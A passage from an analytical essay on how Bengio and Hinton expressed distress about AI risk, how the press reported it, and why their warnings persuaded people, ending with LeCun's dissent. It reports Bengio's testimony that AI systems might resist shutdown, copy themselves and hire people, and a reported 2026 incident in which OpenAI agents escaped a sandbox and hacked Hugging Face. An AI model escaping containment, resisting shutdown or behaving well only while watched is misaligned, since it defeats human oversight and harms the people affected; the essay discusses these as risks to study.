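| Pringle's paraphrase | He is questioning his life's work, and his direction and identity are no longer clear to him |
| Bengio's own account, August | The situation is emotionally challenging, especially for someone who has built a career and an identity around doing good |

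Writers retelling the story changed "lost" to "regret", just as they had changed Hinton's partial regret to full regret. Pringle's headline, published the same morning, said Bengio had regrets over his life's work. The newsletter item *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* said he had "expressed regret". Landymore's article, *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, opened by saying that Bengio was starting to feel "a little blue". None of the three quotes Bengio using the word "regret".

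Two other remarks from the interview come closer to regret than "lost" does. Landymore reports Bengio saying that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop. Bengio also compared AI to climate change, saying "it would be better if we hadn't" put the carbon in the atmosphere, but that it was never too late to improve. Someone could say both without thinking that he had acted wrongly, because the first remark depends on knowledge he did not have and the second is about what people have done collectively.

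### The denial

Hinton had objected to the New York Times article on the day it came out, but Bengio took ten weeks to object to the BBC's. On 12 August he published an essay on his blog that begins with the BBC headline, which he calls a statement he never made, "not to the BBC nor to any other media". He writes that he actually said "it is challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially if, like him, they have built their career and identity around bringing something useful and good to society, humanity and science.

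This partly matches the press reports. Pringle and Reynolds quote the same sentence but stop at "inside". In Bengio's version, the rest of the sentence mentions both his career and his identity, and is probably the source of the paraphrase. But his essay does not include the sentence "You could say I feel lost".

Both accounts could still be accurate if Bengio was denying only the headline. He would then have said that he felt lost and, separately, that the situation was hard for someone with his career, and the headline joined the two. "You could say" also sounds like he was accepting a description, perhaps one the interviewer had offered. This reading is likelier because it doesn't require anyone to have invented or forgotten anything, but it doesn't explain why he offered the other sentence as what he "actually said", as if it replaced the one about being lost. If he meant to deny the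 quotation too, then either the BBC misquoted him or he had forgotten his words by August, which a recording of the interview would settle.

### What he says he was going through

Bengio writes in the essay that he was changing his mind about "something very personal": whether his work on its current course, the race to close the gap between existing AI and human-level intelligence, fitted his values. So he was questioning what to do next at least as much as what he had already done, which the phrase "life's work" does not convey.

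Bengio's reasons for believing he was doing good had changed over the years. For most of his career he saw his research as a pure pursuit of knowledge, "beautiful, but mostly detached from society". When industry took up deep learning in the 2010s, he began to think about its effects and added work on drug discovery and climate change. He later told the US Senate that, as a professor with a large research group, he had considered it his responsibility to work on uses of AI that private investors might neglect. So by 2023 he had good reasons to think well of himself, which made the new question harder to face.

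Bengio writes that when he read Stuart Russell's argument about losing control of AI, he had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

Once the danger seemed close, Bengio could no longer do that. Accepting it meant questioning "our own role, the value of our work, our own sense of value". He argues that most people want to see themselves as fundamentally good, and that this belief gives them the energy to work. The idea that they may have contributed to something greatly destructive is painful, so they tend to push it aside or look for reassuring arguments. The benefits of AI did not reassure him, because he thought none could make up for a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war.

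He then writes about his grandchild, who was 20 months old. He could not rationally rule out a catastrophe, or ignore what he felt for the child and the many other people a catastrophe might harm. He writes that "some days" he wishes he could brush these thoughts away, or be as he was before 2023. Thinking of one particular person seems to have made the danger real to him in a way that Russell's argument had not.

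In the essay, Bengio also admits fault more plainly than in any of the reports it disputes. He writes that he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore that his research could be used for harm as well as good, and that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control. Three months earlier, Hinton had told the Spectator that working on AI was a wise decision at the time. Bengio faults himself for not thinking hard enough about where his research might lead, a criticism that applies even if nobody could have predicted ChatGPT. He does not say that he should never have done the research.

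Later that August he used a much stronger comparison. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He said only that the work "may" prove catastrophic, but the comparison still makes it hard to read his denial as a claim that he was not distressed. He objected to a particular sentence, and the feeling he described in its place was at least as painful.

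He also told TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity". In June he had told Mannie (2023), "I think humanity can pull it off", reasoning that countries might cooperate because everyone would lose if humanity went extinct. In Maclean's *The Power List* (2024) he said, "I've always been a positive person." These remarks are compatible if he meant that things were going badly, that people could still change course, and that he was naturally inclined to look for what might help. He told TIME that he could not bring the risks to zero, but that if people could make bad outcomes ten times less likely, they should.

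### Why researchers disagree

Bengio used his own experience to explain why he and his colleagues, who were generally rational people with similar values, disagreed strongly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. He thought part of the reason was psychological. He had already told The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023 that it is "more psychologically comfortable" for researchers to think their subject is good for humanity than to think it could be very destructive.

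He also thought that researchers were too committed to one view, and compared this to a problem in machine learning. If someone trains several models on the same data, and each learns only the explanation that fits best, the models will tend to agree where there is plenty of data but may disagree sharply where there is little. Nobody has data on living with machines smarter than people, so confident predictions about it are likely to diverge in the same way.

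Bengio proposes a Bayesian remedy, which is to keep every view that is consistent with the facts and with logic, and to give each some weight. For example, if one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 30 per cent, someone who trusts them equally should work with 15.5 per cent. On this approach, nobody is entitled to be certain of doom or to dismiss the danger as science fiction. He points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. An obvious weakness of the method is that a biased person can choose the weights to suit the conclusion they want.

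Bengio did not think uncertainty justified waiting. He borrows an example from early nuclear physics. Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10 per cent possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, and considered it conservative to play that down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio concludes that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, while decision-makers should still guard against a serious possibility. The distinction is sound, but the example makes Szilard's approach look better because the chain reaction turned out to be possible. Many other feared developments never happened, and precautions against them had drawbacks too.

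A larger problem with the psychological explanation is that motives can lead people to exaggerate the risks of AI as well as to dismiss them. A scientist who has publicly changed his mind has a new position to defend. Warnings bring attention, invitations and money for safety research, and it may be flattering to think that one's own invention could end the world. Bengio admits that his thinking is probably still biased, and he asks people on both sides, "including myself of course", to examine the feelings behind their certainty. But he writes at length about why denying the risks is comforting and does not discuss what people gain by warning about them.

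A shared motive also does not explain why Bengio, Hinton and LeCun came to different conclusions, since all three had spent their careers on the same technology and had similar reasons to think well of it. LeCun's job at Meta is not enough to explain his view, because Hinton became alarmed while still working for Google. Technical forecasts do not explain the split either. Bengio told the Senate that all three had shortened their estimates of when human-level AI might arrive. He said that he and LeCun thought current systems still lacked something needed for reasoning, while Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known. Bengio therefore shared Hinton's view of the danger even though he agreed with LeCun about how AI worked. He and LeCun disagreed mainly about what a very capable system would do and whether people could control it. Researchers can address that question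 through arguments and experiments, but not by guessing at anyone's motives.

The explanation fits Bengio's own past better, although it is hard to test even there. He used to believe that human-level AI was far off, which was a respectable reason for setting the danger aside. When that belief changed, his view of the danger changed too, which would make sense even in someone with no bias. The only evidence that he was also protecting his self-image is his own recollection of looking away. That recollection is believable, partly because it does him no credit, but people do not report their own motives very reliably.

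Bengio discussed the disagreement again that October in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio* (2023), along with attention-grabbing headlines and taboos among AI researchers. By the following spring he was less even-handed, telling Maclean's that the hardest thing for him psychologically was unproductive debate with friends who refused to consider "what they think is speculation and what I think is cautious reasoning".

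### What he did meanwhile

Although Bengio was reported to have lost his direction, he was very active in public. He took part in the Munk Debate on AI in June and testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. Hendrix (2023) notes in *Transcript* that the other witnesses were Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, explained the control problem to the senators by comparing it to a contract. A company that hires another cannot list every circumstance, so the contractor can follow the agreement's wording and still defeat its purpose. The same problem arises when people give an AI system a goal. The system may also resist being turned off because it works out that this would stop it from reaching the goal. Lawmakers usually close a loophole after somebody has exploited it, but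 Bengio thought there might be only a few chances to correct such mistakes with a superhuman system.

He told the senators that an AI needs four things to cause major harm, and that governments could act on each:

- **Access.** Someone has to be able to use or alter the system. Bengio proposed licences for the people and companies that handle the most capable ones.
- **Misalignment.** The system's goals have to differ from what people intended, or from society's values. He wanted independent audits, and a ban on powerful systems that were not convincingly safe.
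- **Intellectual power.** The system has to understand the world well enough to make effective plans. Developers would have to register any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- **Scope of action.** The system has to be able to affect the world, directly or through people. He suggested limits on what highly capable systems could do through the internet and other tools.

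If harm requires all four, blocking any one of them should prevent it, but the four are not independent. Bengio asked the senators whether a superhuman AI with internet access could copy itself to other computers, earn money and pay people to act for it. A system that could do those things could widen its own scope of action, so limits on scope would be weakest against the most capable systems. He therefore had reason to ask for all four kinds of control.

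He also asked for binding national and international rules, much more research on safety, and a network of secure laboratories in several countries to develop defences against dangerous AI. He wanted non-profit organisations, independent of governments, to lead these laboratories. Some of his proposals would have restricted researchers like himself. He suggested ethics boards for university laboratories as well as companies, and wanted only licensed organisations to have the code and trained models of the most advanced systems.

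In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), written for a US advisory committee's meeting on 3 August, he estimated that misuse of AI could directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. In early November, at an international AI summit in Britain, he became the leader of a team that would write a report on AI safety (Taipei Times, 2023). On 6 December he submitted *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios".

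His own research changed more slowly. In the August essay he included himself, "until now", among those racing to build systems that nobody knew how to control. At the end of that month he told TIME he intended to start moving his work towards safety. Maclean's reported that by the spring of 2024 he had completely redirected his research at Mila towards controlling AI.

<!-- Note to editor: this section does not use S7 or S8. The researcher's tool barred the BBC page and said not to seek it elsewhere, and both are copies of it. The requested check for changes between the BBC's versions is therefore missing. The BBC's wording comes from S6, S11, S12 and S13. -->

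## Why distress from the founders carried unusual weight

Bostrom and Russell had argued for years before 2023 that people could lose control of machines, and Hinton had described the danger to a reporter in 2015. The argument drew far more attention when two founders of deep learning sounded frightened by it. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a radio interview broadcast after he left Google, host Brooke Gladstone said the warnings "hit differently" coming from Hinton because he had helped develop the technology since the 1970s.

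Several things could explain why distress from Hinton and Bengio carried unusual weight. They knew the subject, they had changed their minds, they seemed to be speaking against their own interest and suffering for it, and they fitted a familiar story. Some of these are reasons to believe a warning, while others only explain why people noticed it.

### What they knew

Hinton and Bengio understood as well as anyone alive how neural networks learn. Most people who tried ChatGPT could see that it was impressive, but they could not tell whether it was surprising. Hinton and Bengio, who had worked on such networks since the 1980s, told them that it had arrived decades early. Bengio could also draw on his own unfinished research.

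Knowing how to build a neural network is different from knowing how a machine more capable than people would behave. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew these ideas least were also the least worried. Experts may dismiss a danger they haven't studied, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. Bengio himself was fairly new to AI safety. In a comment on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), von Wendt's forum post about a debate on existential risk in which Bengio had taken part, he wrote that he had read a few safety papers over about a decade and had only recently begun to write about safety.

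*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of American adults surveyed from 2023 to 2025 viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. An AI scientist who urges prudence might therefore stand out from the profession, although the study did not test that.

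LeCun had the same kind of knowledge and was not alarmed. Hinton and Bengio's expertise was a good reason to hear them out, but people could not use expertise alone to decide which of the three founders to believe.

### Speaking against their interest

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker if people believed it. Someone might make a claim that benefits him whether or not it is true, but when he stands to lose by it, the most likely explanation is that he thinks it is true. Psychologists have tested whether listeners reason this way. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and colleagues in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive.

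Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken ran a more revealing experiment, published in 1978. Wood (1978) describes it in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the problem so that participants began with no preference, then gave them a pro-environment campaign speech by a lawyer who was running for mayor.

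The speech always took the environmental side, but the researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer. Some learned that he had worked either with industry or with environmentalists. Others learned that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and people who lived off tourism. When he had worked with environmentalists, participants found him sincere but thought his background had distorted his view of the facts, and he persuaded them less than when he had worked with industry. When he told an environmentalist audience what it wanted to hear, participants doubted that he meant it, and he again persuaded them less.

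Wood calls the first problem knowledge bias, in which the speaker sees the facts wrongly, and the second reporting bias, in which he sees them correctly but does not report them honestly. Hinton's job at Google gave people reason to expect reporting bias, and he removed that reason by leaving, as he intended. This mattered less for Bengio, a professor with no comparable employer. But people would expect both men to have a knowledge bias in favour of neural networks, because they had spent their careers defending the technology against colleagues who thought it would never work. Their warnings went against that bias, much as the industry lawyer's speech went against his.

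Wood's thesis also predicted a limit to this effect. If a speaker's position was very far from a listener's own, she expected the listener to attribute it to some bias rather than to the facts, even if it was surprising to hear it from that speaker. On that view, people who thought human extinction by AI absurd would have attributed Hinton's warning to something wrong with him rather than to anything he had discovered.

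The founders' interests were not clear-cut either. A warning that AI could end the world also advertises how powerful AI is, though people have mostly suspected the companies of this motive. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) gives both sides of the case for chief executives who predict disaster. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, defended their "intellectual honesty", and Axios pointed out that frightened voters might demand regulation, which would hurt the companies. Hinton and Bengio were easier to believe than the executives because they were not selling AI products. They still gained public attention, which is useful to a scientist with a cause. Hinton said of his Nobel Prize, in the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm* (2024), "It will make people take me more seriously."

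### Changing their minds

Gladstone's broadcast let listeners hear Hinton before and after he changed his mind. She had recorded most of the interview in January 2023, while he still worked at Google. When she asked which uses of AI concerned him, he named autonomous weapons. He expected "lots of wonderful new things", though he was hesitant to predict more than about five years ahead, and added that all this would be good "in a sensible society". In a clip recorded after he left Google, he said people should worry about "how we stop these things getting control over us".

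Researchers call an argument from someone who used to hold the opposite view a conversion message. The best-known test of one concerns genetically modified crops. Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who had helped lead the movement against them, explained in a speech in 2013 why he now supported them. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion messages and attitude change*, showed 727 American adults one of three videos cut from the speech:

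- In the first, 90 seconds long, Lynas gave four arguments for the crops, for instance that they need less insecticide.
- In the second, of about the same length, he also described his old beliefs and called them myths.
- The third added nearly two minutes on how he had changed his mind. He had noticed that he defended the science on climate change while rejecting the science on crops, and had then read more of the research.

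Viewers of the second and third videos rated Lynas only 0.02 and 0.13 of a point higher for honesty and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Those differences could easily be chance, so they give little support to the idea that listeners reward a convert for his courage. The viewers did rate his arguments 0.28 of a point stronger. Each extra point of argument strength went with a rise of 0.53 on the scale that Lyons and colleagues used for attitudes to the crops, so the stronger-seeming arguments account for a rise of about 0.15 (0.28 × 0.53). That is a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ. The long explanation worked no better than the short one.

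The study has several weaknesses as a guide to Hinton and Bengio. In both conversion videos, Lynas raised the case against the crops and answered it, which tends to make an argument seem stronger whoever gives it. More than half of those who saw the first video also believed he had changed his mind, so the groups differed less than the researchers intended. The researchers asked about attitudes before arguments, and people who had already warmed to the crops may have judged the arguments for them more favourably. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a change from support to opposition might work differently, and Hinton and Bengio changed in that direction, from enthusiasm to fear.

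*Re-Routing Persuasion*, a later study by Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, tested conversion messages on American adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. The messages improved attitudes to vaccination more than one-sided messages did, but they did not directly reduce resistance to getting vaccinated. The University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations* reports the researchers' explanation that participants first recognised their own state of mind in the speaker's and then began to examine his arguments more closely. If so, a conversion should count most with people who hold the convert's old opinion. For Hinton and Bengio, those people were other AI researchers, who had also assumed that the danger was decades away, rather than newspaper readers, most of whom had no earlier opinion about it.

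Another reason for caution is that the evidence that changed the founders' minds was largely public. Anyone could try ChatGPT and GPT-4, and anyone can read the argument about copies of an AI model sharing what they learn. A listener who has already taken account of this evidence should not count it again because Hinton and Bengio found it alarming. Their testimony adds an expert opinion on how much the evidence matters, which is useful, but less so than a secret discovery would have been.

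### What it cost them

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere speaker would have avoided it. Hinton's resignation is a poor example because he had planned to retire at that age anyway. Neither he nor Bengio had disowned his legacy. Hinton had not given up fame either. By December 2024, strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence on a plane to Toronto.

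Bengio's sacrifices were less visible than Hinton's and probably larger. He kept his job, but he redirected his research and had painful arguments with friends. Most of this came after May 2023, so it cannot explain the attention he received then.

Reporters therefore exaggerated the founders' personal sacrifice more than any other part of the story, and Hinton, whom they credited with it most often, sacrificed the least. The experiment with Lynas suggests that the sacrifice may not have mattered much. He too had publicly turned against his own movement, and viewers gave him no detectable credit for it.

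### The inventor who fears the invention

Readers could follow a story about a man frightened by his own creation without understanding backpropagation. Newser compared Hinton to Victor Frankenstein, and other outlets compared him to the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Horváthová (2025), in a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, studied how British news coverage of AI as an existential risk mixes science fiction with discussion of the real world.

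Hinton's life was unusually good material for such a story. In the profile that Scanlan annotated, Rothman writes that Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s and was not bothered that Skynet, the film's world-destroying AI, was a neural network. He was pleased to see the technology portrayed as promising. Rothman told Scanlan that a profile of Hinton had seemed a good idea for the magazine's AI issue, especially given his "recent emergence as someone sounding the alarm".

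The Frankenstein story applies to both men but gives no evidence about AI, and it may even have distorted the evidence. Frankenstein repents of making his creature, so an editor who has him in mind will expect remorse, which might help explain why so many headlines left out the words "a part of him".

The warnings were probably easier to remember because they came from founders of the field. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discount what an untrustworthy source tells them, but do so less as they forget where they heard it. A trusted speaker's advantage should fade in the same way, unless people remember who the speaker is. Hinton's nickname, "the godfather of AI", makes him hard to forget.

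A speaker's influence also depends on the listener. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave students a message with two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable person. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more when they read six arguments, and likability made no difference. Those who did not expect to discuss it changed their opinions more when the person was likable. The result suggests that the founders' standing would count more with casual readers of the news than with officials who had to decide what to do, although the study tested likability, not authority.

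### A worked example

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, shows how a founder's warning could be stronger evidence than a campaigner's. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger from AI is serious. She can picture this as 1,000 possible worlds, 100 of them with serious danger. A professional campaigner would warn the public in 90 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 60 per cent of the safe ones. That makes 90 warnings in dangerous worlds and 540 in safe ones. When the reader hears the campaigner's warning, she knows she is in one of those 630 worlds. Since 90 of them are dangerous, her estimate rises only from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

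A founder of the field is more reluctant to warn than the campaigner. He would do so in 30 per cent of the 100 dangerous worlds and 5 per cent of the 900 safe ones, or 30 and 45 worlds respectively. Hearing him therefore raises the probability of serious danger to 30 out of 75, or 40 per cent. His warning is stronger evidence because he is six times as likely to give it in a dangerous world as in a safe one, compared with one and a half times for the campaigner.

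Now a second founder also warns. If he had reached his view independently, with the same 30 and 5 per cent chances of warning in dangerous and safe worlds, the probability of danger would rise from 40 to 80 per cent. But if the two men talk to each other, the second may well follow the first whether or not the first is right. If, once the first has warned, the second does so in 60 per cent of dangerous worlds and 50 per cent of safe ones, the probability rises only to 44 per cent.

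Finally, a third founder rejects the warning, as LeCun did when he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). If a founder would reject the warning in 40 per cent of the worlds where AI is dangerous and 80 per cent of those where it is safe, the probability of danger drops to 29 per cent.

| What the reader has heard | Chance that the danger is serious (invented numbers) |
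|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| A campaigner's warning | 14% |
| One founder's warning | 40% |
| Two founders' warnings, reached separately | 80% |
| Two founders' warnings, the second influenced by the first | 44% |
| The same two warnings, and a third founder's rejection | 29% |

Hinton and Bengio reached their views only partly independently. Each had reasons from his own research, but they had known each other since the 1980s and were reacting to the same chatbots. Bengio also took from Hinton the argument that copies of an AI model can share what they learn. Other people influenced them too. Hinton says that Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague who works on AI safety, convinced him to go public.

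Any judgment of how much weight Hinton's and Bengio's distress deserves has to include LeCun. The three men shared the Turing Award years before any of them was known for warning about AI, so a reader who counts only the two who became frightened is choosing evidence after seeing it.

The weakest number in the example is the founders' 5 per cent false-alarm rate, because nobody knows the true rate. If founders raise false alarms in 15 per cent of safe worlds, one founder's warning brings the reader's estimate of the danger only to 18 per cent, barely above the 14 per cent that follows a campaigner's warning. People may well guess the false-alarm rate too low, because inventors of technologies that later caused disasters are easier to remember than inventors who worried for nothing.

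### Distress and accuracy

The example leaves out distress because it assumes that the founder is sincere. Distress matters to a listener who doubts that. Hinton's account of months without sleep and Bengio's wish to be as he was before 2023 are easy to believe, and they make it unlikely that either man was pretending. A reader who had given the warning less weight because she suspected pretence would have reason to raise her estimate towards 40 per cent, but not beyond it.

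The participants in the experiment about the polluted river discounted a speech they thought was sincere, because a speaker who isn't lying can still be mistaken.

Distress can show how strongly someone believes something, but it also depends on their temperament and what they stand to lose. By Bengio's own account, for example, thinking of his grandchild made the danger feel real to him, though this did not strengthen Russell's argument.

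Readers can also easily count one belief several times. Hinton's warning, resignation and sleeplessness all came from the same change of mind, so if he was mistaken, one mistake would explain all three.

People can check an argument without knowing anything about the person who made it. Anyone can examine whether a system trained on rewards might learn the wrong goal, and researchers can test this with experiments. The founders' distress was a good reason to look at the arguments, but it could not settle whether the arguments were right.

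### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the BBC's headline, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, spoke for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who thought the fear had no scientific basis, spoke against it. The audience voted before and after hearing them.

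Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion, 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64 per cent supported it and 36 per cent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. An earlier count, which von Wendt saw at the end of the video, showed support falling to 61 per cent.

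The result is much less reliable than it looks. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email, and von Wendt notes that outsiders didn't know how many people answered. The people who replied were not a random sample of the audience, and even a random sample of 500 would have had a margin of error of about 4 points, more than the whole swing.

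A few days later, a notice from Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes don't show that either, because they give only the net change, and many more people may have switched in both directions. If a tenth of each side had changed its mind, for example, support would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, ending at about 64 per cent. A large majority tends to shrink when people switch at random because it has more people to lose, even if both sides argue equally well.

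According to von Wendt's summary, Bengio told the audience that he had changed his mind. This conversion message did not visibly win anyone over. But his opponent LeCun was also a founder, and could match whatever authority Bengio had from his past work. The audience had also had weeks of news about the founders' fears before the first vote, so those fears may already have helped to produce the 67 per cent.

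### Polls before and after May 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June. Between the two polls, Hinton left Google, hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction, and the BBC published its interview with Bengio.

Public worry barely moved. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent of adults in April and 68 per cent in June worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. A randomly chosen person from June had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. People can come to believe in a danger without thinking about it every day, but the polls do not show whether that belief grew, because the organisation changed its question about extinction between them from a choice of phrases to a percentage.

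British figures changed more. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that when people were asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5 per cent chose robots or AI in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent after the extinction statement. No other cause gained ground in the 15 months after February 2022. Yet people were no more likely than a year earlier to expect human extinction in their lifetime. When YouGov asked separately what first came to mind about AI, 52 per cent thought of everyday matters such as jobs and only 17 per cent thought of an apocalypse.

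The British increase cannot be credited to the founders alone. The 15 months also included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and warnings from the heads of the AI companies. The American polls were much closer together in time, but several events happened between them too. No poll compared people who had heard of Hinton or Bengio with people who had not. Even that comparison would be weak evidence, since people who follow AI news probably differ from the rest in other ways.

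Rethink Priorities estimated that 59 per cent of American adults agreed with the extinction statement in June 2023. In July, YouGov found that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares that figure with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The statement did not exist before 30 May 2023, so there are no earlier figures to compare with these.

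Polls about the pause letter give a small hint of how much endorsements matter. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a pause in three ways. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and one briefly stated the opposing case. Support was between 58 and 61 per cent in all three. Rethink Priorities referred only to "some" technology leaders, added that others disagreed, and found 51 per cent support. The weaker endorsement may partly explain the lower figure, but the two organisations also used different samples.

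Later research has looked mostly at what people hear about AI, and less at who tells them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every group, while jobs and children did best. If that holds generally, Hinton and Bengio attracted attention in 2023 with a subject that usually fails to move people. Who was speaking may have mattered a good deal, or the press attention may not have created much public concern.

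To test whether the founders' distress carried unusual weight, researchers would have to give people the same warning and change only the speaker. *Data for* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment of roughly this kind. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and answered questions about how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. None of the sources was a scientist who had helped invent the technology and now wished he had thought harder about it.

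## The critics who rejected the founders' authority, and the replies

Yann LeCun had the same qualifications that made people listen to Hinton and Bengio, and he thought they were wrong. Other critics denied that inventing deep learning made anyone an authority on catastrophe, complained about what the warnings left out, or suspected that Hinton and Bengio benefited from expressing remorse in public.

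### LeCun's dissent

LeCun's oldest argument is that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He and a co-author made it in a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, which Fortune quoted in its report on Bengio's distress. The two traits went together in our primate ancestors, they wrote, because clever animals could rise in the group and leave more offspring. But they argued that intelligence alone no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do, so engineers need not give machines the drive that humans evolved.

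This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but Hinton's argument does not depend on such a drive. He thinks a capable system might seek control because control helps with almost any task. LeCun could reply that a system with a use for control would not necessarily seize it, and that engineers can train a system to stay within limits. Experiments are needed to find out whether that training would hold in a system more capable than its trainers, because the analogy with horns cannot settle it.

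LeCun also has a technical reason for calm. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports his view that language models, which learn to predict text, do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions. He wants to replace them with world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. His company, AMI Labs, uses a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Given a film of a glass sliding off a table, such a network turns each frame into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list rather than every pixel of the next frame. It can then ignore the flicker of light on the glass and still predict that the glass will fall.

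*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LeCun explained why he had left Meta to try to build machines that can foresee the results of their actions, and why he considers large language models a dead end. If he is right about language models, people have longer to prepare. But the machines he is trying to build would be better than a chatbot at achieving their goals. In 2023 Bengio also thought that language models lacked something important, and he was frightened because he thought his own research might soon supply it.

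*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, covers LeCun's appearance in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's systems mostly reproduce knowledge people already have. He now makes a large exception for mathematics and software development. Software runs banks, hospitals and power grids, so a system that is good at developing it could do a lot of damage without understanding how physical objects behave.

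In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of computer security.

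He is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped this attack. But his explanation also gives considerable support to Bengio, who had told the US Senate in 2023 that an AI system, like a contractor, could follow the wording of its instructions and defeat their purpose. An agent that breaks into another company while doing what it was asked is an example of that problem. And if leading companies cannot build a sound sandbox for the agents they have now, it is hard to be confident that they will build sound ones for stronger agents.

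LeCun's best argument, which he made in Seoul, is that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the next design. The same method will work for AI if AI fails in small ways first, and LeCun could count the attack on Hugging Face as one such failure.

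Hinton's reply to such optimism is that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Learning from accidents works only if the early ones resemble the worst one. It would fail if a capable system, like Bengio's caged bear, behaved well only while people could correct it. Neither man can yet show which kind of failure to expect.

Their disagreement affects what governments should regulate. In 2023 LeCun said he was "all for regulating products" but saw no point in regulating research, which produces the knowledge needed to make AI safer. The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to exempt research. The agents were OpenAI's and should have been in its sandbox, so rules that apply only when a company sells a product would probably have come too late.

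LeCun's opinion has not changed since he left Meta, though people used to explain his calm by his job there. His new company, AMI Labs, stands to gain if language models disappoint, but he was calling fears of a takeover exaggerated long before he founded it. Because he disagrees, nobody can present the danger as the settled view of the people who invented deep learning. His strongest technical point concerns today's language models, while Hinton and Bengio are most afraid of what will follow them, so his dissent does not show that the danger is small.

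### People whom AI had already harmed

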